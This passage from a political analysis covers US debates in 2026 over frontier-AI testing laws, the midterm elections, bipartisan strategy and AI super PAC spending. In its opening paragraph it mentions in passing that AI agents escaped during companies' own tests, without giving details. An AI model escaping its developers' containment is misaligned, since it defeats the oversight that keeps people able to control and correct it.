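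The argument about China is stronger against a moratorium, which Bernie Sanders was about to propose, than against the senators' draft, which would have paused nothing unless the government found a particular model unsafe. Self-regulation was also hard to recommend that summer, because the agents had escaped during the companies' own tests. Thom Tillis, the retiring North Carolina Republican, took a more careful position. He rejected the idea that the danger was a hoax, but wanted the industry to work out its own rules first, with penalties for companies that broke them, and Congress to then write some of those rules into law.

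Trump had called the danger a hoax the day before Johnson spoke. In posts on September 14, he wrote that strong regulation would drive AI companies into bankruptcy and that China was doing nothing to restrain its own industry. He claimed that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. The claim has some basis, since his Commerce Department had restricted Anthropic's foreign sales in June. But that decision concerned one company and did not give the government a regular way to find out which models were dangerous.

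Thune, however, had spoken privately with Trump and told Kight that the president was "not really dug in" against guardrails. He thought Trump disliked the "paranoia and noise" and preferred companies to secure their own systems. Thune himself said "the threats are real" but accused some people of fearmongering.

Trump's later statements mostly support that reading. On September 29, the day the standstill became public, he signed the White House Accord, which is voluntary. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

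His tone changed a good deal in two months, but his position on legislation changed much less. He could favor guardrails and still oppose robust regulation by leaving the guardrails to companies. A Republican senator looking for a party cue could take the November remarks as permission to discuss AI safety, but not as a promise to sign a law requiring testing.

### What the midterms changed

In November, Democrats won both chambers by wide margins. People disagree about how much AI affected the result. Sanders told CNN that AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country" (quoted in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, 2026). Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* found little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also noted that the AI industry's campaign groups had done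 poorly and pro-safety groups had done well.

The second view seems better supported. Few voters had called AI a top issue in the early summer, and a national swing that large usually has broader causes. The campaign groups' record is hard to interpret because such groups often back candidates who were likely to win anyway. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, candidates of both parties also talked about other AI issues, including lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. A new member who won on electricity bills has no particular mandate to require tests of frontier models.

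The election put Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, in line to chair it from January, which would let her schedule a markup of a bill with mandatory testing. Democrats may have expected in September to gain seats, which would have given them a reason to reject a weak bill and wait, although none of the negotiators gave that explanation.

On November 19, House members from both parties announced the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Its chairs are George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who cosponsored the House's kill switch bill. Whitesides said the members would propose and endorse legislation and, after a serious incident, bring developers, independent experts and officials together to brief Congress quickly. He told Politico that most other groups in the House either educated members or wrote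 bills within one party.

Seven of the caucus's 26 members are Republicans, which Wheatley calls surprising given the White House's opposition to heavy regulation. They outnumber the three Republicans who sponsored the FRONTIER Act but make up only about 3 percent of House Republicans. Joining a caucus is also weaker evidence of agreement than sponsoring a bill, because members don't have to endorse any text. Whitesides described the aim as "smart, targeted solutions" between doing nothing and banning AI, which could include either optional or mandatory testing.

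Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has suggested a committee of both chambers and both parties, modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Congress created that committee in 1946 to oversee nuclear technology, and unlike a caucus, it could send bills to the floor. Solender reported that Ted Lieu had privately proposed creating a bipartisan select committee in the House if Democrats won the chamber.

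Some critics of the AI companies don't think Congress is the right place to act. Thomas Massie, a departing Kentucky Republican, said that technology executives write the rules for their own industry and fund the politicians who pass them. He wanted a president and cabinet who would end this. People who shared his suspicion could cite the leaked Anthropic draft as an example, although companies and advocacy groups of all kinds send Congress draft bills.

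### The lame-duck session

Cruz had said a markup could follow the election, but by early December the three senators had apparently neither held one nor introduced their bill. Meanwhile, the House sponsors of stronger testing bills published new texts, and Democrats were preparing to address what Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) called AI's "worst harms". The final House text of the defense bill also included the chip export controls.

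Leaders found room for chip controls in a must-pass bill, so they could presumably have added an agreement on frontier testing if the senators had reached one. This makes lack of time a less convincing explanation for why the Senate bill stalled. A late deal was still possible before the session ended, but Republicans would need Democratic votes, and Democrats could expect better terms in January.

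Smith (2026) argues in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the midterms could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Democrats will still need votes from some Republican senators to pass the standard over a filibuster. Thune and Cruz are obvious senators to ask, since both have already worked on a bill that could block a model. They would still have to decide whether a company may refuse the test.

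## Should advocates of AI safety seek agreement between the parties?

From January 2027 Democrats will control both chambers of Congress, but they can't pass a testing law by themselves while Trump can veto it. Advocates of AI safety disagree about how to get the Republican support they need. Some want to keep the issue from becoming partisan. Others would rather have one party campaign on it until the other has to follow.

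### Why advocates want both parties

In *Unified or divided government?*, Curry and Lee (2020) summarize the evidence from *The Limits of Party*, their book on lawmaking in a polarized Congress. About 90 percent of new laws pass the House with most members of both parties in favor, and party-line laws are no more common than they were in the 1970s. Of the landmark laws Congress has passed since 2010, 90 percent had the support of most of the minority party in at least one chamber.

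These figures cover only bills that became law. Because the filibuster kills many partisan bills, they don't show how often a party succeeds when it tries to act alone. Curry and Lee therefore also tracked 265 goals that majority parties in Congress set between 1985 and 2018. Parties that controlled the whole government failed completely on 43 percent of their goals, compared with 49 percent when the parties shared control. A majority got its way over strong opposition from the minority only 19 times. The Niskanen Center adds that this happens somewhat more often with landmark laws passed when one party controls the whole government, though still with fewer than half of those laws in the Senate.

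The research also casts doubt on a plan to win over just the four Republican senators Democrats need to end a filibuster. A Republican aide told Curry and Lee that it was hard to write a bill that would attract eight Democrats but not thirty, because members "tend to go in groups". If Republicans behave the same way, a deal with Republican leaders that brings in twenty senators may be easier for Democrats to get than the votes of four who would have to defy those leaders.

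Advocates also expect a law with votes from both parties to last longer. Curry and Lee's figures don't measure this, and the best-known examples conflict. Democrats passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010 without Republican votes, and it survived when Republicans tried to repeal it in 2017. They passed their 2022 climate law the same way, and in 2025 Republicans ended many of its tax credits early. The health law had millions of beneficiaries who would notice losing their insurance. Most people who benefit from a testing law won't know it, because the benefit is that a harm is prevented. A testing law may therefore need support from both parties more than the health law did.

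Another worry is that if AI safety becomes one party's cause, the other party will undo whatever it achieves. Some advocates blame their own movement for relying on Biden's executive order, which had no Republican sponsor and which Trump quickly revoked. They would back only bills with sponsors from both parties. But any president can revoke an executive order, whoever supported it. The testing body also survived the revocation, so Republican hostility to AI safety in 2025 was evidently widespread but not very strong.

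### What a joint bill can cost

A joint bill usually loses its most ambitious parts. In Curry and Lee's study, 60 percent of the majority parties' successes under divided government, and 38 percent under unified government, involved backing down, or dropping controversial provisions to win votes from the other side. In the Senate talks of 2026, the disputed provision was compulsory testing, and a bill without it might be only a pseudo-consensus. But backing down doesn't always produce a trivial law. Curry and Lee count the welfare reform of 1996 and the No Child Left Behind education law among the results.

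The parties can also trade, with each getting something it wants. In 2007 Democrats raised the minimum wage by agreeing to tax breaks for small businesses. Obernolte and Trahan likewise offered audits in exchange for preemption. Such a trade works only if each side can tolerate what the other gets, and many supporters of testing considered preemption intolerable.

Those who would rely on one party point out that it can sometimes do more alone, as when Democrats in California regulated frontier models without needing Republican votes. A party that adopts a cause also gives it donors, staff and officials who keep working on it while the party is out of power. A cause that neither party adopts may get no floor time, even if it offends nobody. In Washington, however, this argument has little force before 2029 because Trump can veto bills.

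Courting one party can also mean neglecting harms that matter to the other. Advocates who avoid discussing racial bias to keep Republican support have little to offer someone unfairly rejected by hiring software. If they avoid discussing censorship to please Democrats, they may lose people who fear that "safety" will become an excuse for controlling what chatbots can say. A bill limited to catastrophic risks can leave both subjects to other laws, but groups that care most about those subjects then have less reason to campaign for the bill.

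Campaigning through one party might even help change the other's position. The LessWrong user garrison (2026) argues in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* that championing a popular position makes a partisan look better without making the position look worse. According to the post, Trump retreated under fierce partisan criticism on tariffs and on his immigration operation in Minneapolis because both policies were unpopular. Many conservatives, garrison adds, agreed with Bernie Sanders's opposition to Flock's surveillance cameras even as they insulted him.

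The examples are suggestive, but Trump's retreats required him to stop doing something unpopular, while a testing law requires him to accept new powers over companies he has been reluctant to regulate. Cohen's welfare experiment also suggests that a party label can outweigh a policy's content, at least among committed partisans.

Early signs suggest that Republicans may compete for the issue instead of abandoning it. Two days after the midterms, Trump's former press secretary urged his party to put Trump's Accord into law and win the issue back by 2028 (Spicer, 2026, *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*). This would be a real concession, because it could make the Accord's outside audits compulsory, but it is only one opinion piece by someone who no longer holds office. Democrats had also been slow to claim the issue. In September, *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’* (Winsor, 2026) reported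 that Democratic strategists saw anger at technology companies as a natural issue for their party but that its leaders seemed reluctant to take it up.

### Keeping quiet or raising the alarm

"Secret Congress" is a nickname for bipartisan lawmaking that gets little public attention. The theory is that members of Congress lose more by giving the other party a victory once an issue is famous, so committees can agree more easily when the press and the public are paying little attention. Advocates who accept the theory want to keep AI out of the headlines for as long as possible and put testing rules into large bills.

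Curry and Lee's work gives this some support. They list measures that Congress attached to must-pass spending bills in 2019, including money for research on gun violence and a higher minimum age for buying tobacco, and they think few of them could have passed alone. But because these measures were in bills that had to pass, they don't show how much secrecy helped. The record on AI is mixed. Congress adopted its statement on nuclear launches with little publicity, but the quiet attempt to write the AI Safety Institute into law failed in 2024.

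Opponents of regulation can use secrecy too. The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws passed the House partly unnoticed, and the Senate removed it after a public fight. Companies usually have more lobbyists than safety groups, so they may gain more from negotiations held out of public view.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* also argues against the quiet approach, saying that the AI safety community, by working mostly behind the scenes, left a vacuum for industry lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalized individuals to fill. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls for open mass mobilization and says the time for appeasement has passed. It acknowledges that the risk of extinction still sounds like science fiction to most people.

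The case for public pressure rests on the progress made once people were paying attention. The Senate's negotiations on AI testing got going after a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic, and chip controls advanced while Nvidia's troubles were in the news. But the Senate talks still failed, so attention has so far done more to start negotiations on testing than to finish them. The Kids Online Safety Act was also heavily publicized, and it died in the House.

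Advocates also can't choose which part of AI the public notices. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though more people named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living. The question combined AI with data centers, and voters seem to have cared a great deal about the latter, opposing them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November. This pressure could lead Congress to restrict data center construction without having any AI models tested.

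It may be too late to keep AI as a whole out of the headlines. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that the industry's political spending had made AI more visible to voters. Committees might still agree quietly on a particular testing clause, since few people read all of a defense bill thousands of pages long.

### Whether to join other causes

Some advocates advise their colleagues to stay out of political fights that AI safety doesn't require. They accept that rules for companies and treaties with rival countries are political, but see no reason for an AI safety group to take a position on housing or the Middle East. They compare such a group to an astronomer who has found an asteroid that may hit Earth but keeps posting about zoning. Her audience might start to doubt that she believes in the asteroid, and people who dislike her views on zoning would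 have a new reason to ignore her.

This is sensible advice about housing, where an AI group has little influence to lose by keeping quiet. It is harder to apply to other harms from AI, such as lost jobs or chatbots that hurt children. In *I was Zohran’s campaign manager*, themayadecline (2026) wants to unite campaigns against these harms with efforts to prevent extinction. The writer ran Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York and now advises Guardrails Alliance, a political group that attacks candidates close to the AI industry. The writer reasons that AI companies will resist any rule strong enough to reduce the risk of extinction, because it will also reduce their profits. Workers and parents who want other limits on AI face the same opponents, so in this view all these groups would have more power together.

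The premise about profits is plausible for a pause or a ban. It is weaker for testing, because some companies have asked for federal rules, although Anthropic's leaked draft gives reason to doubt how strict they want those rules to be. Calling AI safety a fight against corporate power could also put off conservatives who generally trust business, even if it appeals to a populist like Hawley. A reader replying to a Transformer article warned that this strategy could make the issue openly partisan. The reader thought the populist right would respond to the same dangers in its own terms, such as the prospect of living on government payments with no way to get ahead through work.

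Allies may also want different things from a bill. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes Americans for Responsible Innovation's campaign against Trahan's June draft. He says the group's advertisements focused on the draft's override of state law, which they linked to murders and school shootings, and left out what the draft would do for safety. He thinks the group's alliance with unions, child safety groups and populists was well suited to defeating a moratorium but made compromise difficult, because most of those allies would never accept preemption in exchange for rules on frontier models.

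Leicht liked the draft, so he has a reason to regret its failure. The groups that opposed it hoped for a better offer later, and they were partly right. The broad alliance's three proposals of December 2026 are stricter and leave stronger state laws in place. But they have fewer Republican sponsors, and none has passed so far.

Both sides also cite the history of climate activism. People who want AI safety to stand alone say that climate activists began with a danger to everyone and still ended up in a partisan fight. They blame companies that paid to portray climate policy as a left-wing project, and activists who made this easier by taking up unrelated causes. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, however, credits the climate movement with uniting many groups and making a distant problem tangible by connecting it to immediate harms such as traffic pollution.

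These accounts are compatible. A broad movement helped produce the climate law of 2022, and the party division around it helped Republicans undo much of that law three years later. Whether this counts as a success depends partly on how long a policy needs to last. Someone who thinks the greatest danger from AI will come within a few years might accept a strong law that could be repealed in 2029, but someone who thinks AI testing will be needed for decades probably wouldn't.

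### What the campaign money bought

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) uses a different tracker, which shows $72.3 million, with $44.4 million spent by groups that favored safeguards and $27.9 million by the industry's allies.

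The two largest networks each have one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook. Public First, which Anthropic largely funds, wants stronger safeguards. Its affiliated nonprofit said it had raised $80 million by the end of June (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). The figures below for Leading the Future come from *Leading the Future*, a page on Citation Needed's site tracking technology companies' political spending. The party figures for Public First come from Futurism and go only to June, so the two columns cover different periods.

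| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife Anna ($25 million together) | Anthropic ($40 million) |
| Spending on Democrats | $10.6 million for, $8.2 million against | $11 million by June |
| Spending on Republicans | $18.8 million for, nothing against | $5.2 million by June |
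| Results in November | Lost all three competitive races it entered | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |

Leading the Future directed all its spending against Democrats at Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, who was running in a Democratic primary for a House seat. Public First eventually spent $15 million supporting him, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so although Leading the Future kept a critic out of Congress, it is hard to say what either network gained from its spending. Bores thought the money had made AI a more prominent issue, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes his remarks to The Intercept.

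In the general election, Leading the Future's biggest bet in a competitive race was Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Four of the Republicans Public First supported also lost, and only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. Gage counts eleven wins in eleven attempts for two more populist groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which attacked candidates instead of supporting them. Both groups attacked Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the eleven wins were defeats of ten candidates, nine of them Republicans.

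These results don't show that the partisan strategy works better than Public First's attempt to build support in both parties. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so a group that mostly attacked Republicans was likely to do well whatever it said about AI. For the same reason, the defeats of the Republicans Public First backed don't show that supporting AI safety hurt them.

Win rates can also mislead by including races that a network's candidate was already expected to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) examines Fairshake, the cryptocurrency political network that Leading the Future took as its model. Fairshake's reported success rate was about 92 percent. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Stan reports that Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats. That spending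 may earn a network some gratitude, but it doesn't show that the network can decide a close race.

Fairshake is the best precedent for political spending in both parties. It backed Republicans and Democrats in 2024, and the next year Congress passed a law on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency, with votes from both parties. But few voters followed cryptocurrency policy when Fairshake sought rules friendly to the industry, whereas voters have begun to notice AI, and a rival network will pay to defeat the rules Public First wants.

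Spending in both parties may have kept AI from dividing them more sharply. The most expensive fight was between two Democrats, and Leading the Future supported many Democrats elsewhere, so voters could not have told from its spending alone which party favored regulation. Attack spending was more partisan. Rouhandeh (2026) found in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* that by late October, groups skeptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. A Republican who noticed this might reasonably conclude that AI safety had become a Democratic cause, even though one safety network was also funding Republican campaigns.

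Candidates' own advertising probably did more to associate the issue with a party. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes an analysis that found Democrats running advertisements against technology companies or data centers in more than 130 federal and governors' races. Rouhandeh reports that congressional Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97 on a Newsweek scale from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster), but that views on AI overall were more mixed within each party.

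Leicht thinks money for AI safety should go through many separate groups, including some that conservatives would recognize as their own. If a few organizations speak for the whole cause, opponents can easily attack them and raise money against them. Supporters of a single network reply that Democrats will write most technology regulation and can't do it without unions and child safety groups, so advocates should fund that coalition. The midterms strengthened this reply in the House, where Democrats can now pass a bill alone, but changed less in the Senate, where a testing law still needs Republicans.

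Nobody can yet tell whether the money changed any member's position, because neither chamber has held a floor vote on requiring tests of frontier models. After such a vote, researchers could compare the votes of members a network supported with those of similar members it did not support, but they would have to account for the networks' tendency to choose candidates who already agreed with them.
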